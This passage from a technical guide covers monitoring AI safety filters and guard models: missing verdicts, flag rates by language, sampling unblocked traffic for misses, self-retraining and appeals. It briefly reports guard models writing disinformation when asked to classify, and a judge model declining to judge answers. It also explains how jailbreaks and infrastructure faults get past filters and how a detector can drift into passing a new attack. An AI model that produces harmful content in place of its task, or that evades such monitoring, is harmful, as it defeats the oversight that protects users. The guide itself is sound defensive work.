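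Replies that contain no verdict should be counted separately. Young found that two guard models sometimes wrote harmful material, such as disinformation articles, instead of classifying a prompt. In the tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the model that judged the chatbot's answers declined to judge 240 of 8,003. A second model classified 167 of these as harmful. A system that treats a missing verdict as "safe" could therefore let harmful material through, so a rise in missing verdicts deserves immediate attention.

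Teams should also add new items to the sample regularly, because good results on familiar prompts may not carry over to new ones. Reporting results for old and new items separately preserves the long-term comparison.

### Watching flag rates

The overall flag rate can look normal while the filter works badly for one group of users. In the cascade example, the system blocks 5,650 prompts a day, or about 0.6%. Suppose 2% of traffic is in Portuguese and an update raises the block rate for that language to 3%. Portuguese speakers would see about five times as many blocks, but the total would rise by only 9%, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. The developer should therefore track the rate for each language and each large group of users, such as nurses or security staff, and watch for a jump in one group while the others stay steady.

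A sudden fall in the flag rate may mean that attackers have found a way past the filter, or that the filter has stopped running. Cunningham and colleagues report that faults in their infrastructure created effective jailbreaks, which better classifiers could not have prevented. One simple precaution is to send a test item that the filter should always flag through the live system every few minutes, and to alert somebody if it isn't flagged.

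The escalation rate in a cascade should have its own chart. If it falls from 10% to 6% without an obvious change in traffic, the first filter may have stopped escalating prompts that the accurate filter would have blocked.

### Looking for misses in unflagged traffic

Users complain about false alarms but rarely report misses, so somebody has to look for them. A purely random sample is inefficient. In the cascade example, 345 of the 994,350 unblocked prompts each day are harmful, or about one in 2,900. A reviewer who reads 1,000 unblocked prompts and finds no harmful ones can rule out only a miss rate above about 0.3% of unblocked traffic. A miss rate of 0.3% would still mean nearly 3,000 misses a day and a recall of only 40%.

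Reviewers should sample separately from the unblocked prompts that the cheap filter escalated and those it did not. About one in 400 of the prompts that it escalated and the accurate filter passed is harmful, so reviewers will find the accurate filter's misses much faster in this group than among all unblocked prompts. To find the cheap filter's misses, the developer can run the accurate filter on a random 1% of the prompts that the cheap filter did not escalate, which adds about 9,000 checks a day. In the example, these checks would normally find about one harmful prompt a day, along with some 90 false alarms for people to sort through. If the cheap filter's recall fell to 80%, they would find nine or ten harmful prompts a day.

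Other models can suggest what to review. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests separate models that predict when a guardrail's decision is wrong, and reports that they can identify errors in data from unfamiliar sources. Piet and colleagues test whether the wording of prompts that drew a harmful answer also makes a model answer other forbidden requests. This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 0.2% for a classifier they retrained every week, but it caught some machine-made attacks that the retrained classifier missed. Samples chosen by such methods help reviewers find misses but not estimate how common they are, so some random review is still necessary. Several misses with similar wording are an early sign that a new attack is spreading.

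### Retraining without spoiling the filter

Retraining can keep a filter accurate as attacks slowly change. Using data from 2023, Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector each week on its own outputs, without new human labels. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, this cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on correct labels did no better.

The method needs a reliable initial detector. When the researchers started with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, the detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false-positive rate, compared with 99.8% for retraining on correct labels. Retraining only on the half of the data with the least confident verdicts also made the detector worse. The study assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. If a detector misses the first examples of a new attack, retraining on its own verdicts can cause it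 to start classifying that attack as harmless, so people should keep labelling some of the data. One warning sign is that a retrained filter's verdicts match its old ones almost perfectly, but it catches fewer newly labelled attacks.

### Pruning the reference list and handling appeals

The developer of a similarity or matching filter should record why and when each entry was added to the reference list, how often it has matched, and how often reviewers rejected those matches. A longer list tends to raise more false alarms, so the developer should regularly remove duplicates and entries that mostly match harmless content. The clearest early sign of a bad entry is that it causes a large share of all flags and reviewers overturn most of the flags it causes. Before deleting it, the developer can rescore known attacks without it to check whether other entries still catch them. The developer should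 report a suspected error in a list of child abuse images to the organisation that maintains the list.

Appeals provide new labels if a person who can see the context decides them. It helps to track the share of appeals that succeed for each language and type of content, because a rise often means that a recent change has made the filter too strict. Very few appeals can mean that users can't find the form or don't know that a filter blocked them.

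Training a filter directly on successful appeals is risky. *HaloGuard 2.0* relabelled 19,033 borderline chatbot answers as safe without adding similar unsafe ones. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the filter began to classify whole topics as safe. The paper then paired every safe answer with an unsafe one to the same prompt, of similar vocabulary and length, and had the same model write both so that the filter couldn't separate them by style. For each successful appeal, a developer can likewise add a similar example that the filter should still flag.

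### Preparing for a supplier's withdrawal

Suppliers can end a service, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective. A developer who depends on an outside filter should keep a labelled test set, a record of past scores and at least one tested replacement. Running the replacement in a shadow deployment for a few weeks will show how often it flags content and give the developer time to set a threshold before the replacement's decisions affect anyone.

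The developer also has to decide what happens if the filter stops responding. A children's product might block everything until the filter returns, while a translation tool might let ordinary requests through and turn off only its riskiest features. Early signs that a filter may become unavailable include a notice that the supplier will retire a version, a long gap since the last update, and a growing number of timeouts. Once or twice a year, the developer can rehearse switching to the replacement by turning off the main filter in a test environment. If the replacement doesn't take over, or its flag rate is far from its rate in the shadow deployment, the plan needs fixing before the main filter is withdrawn.
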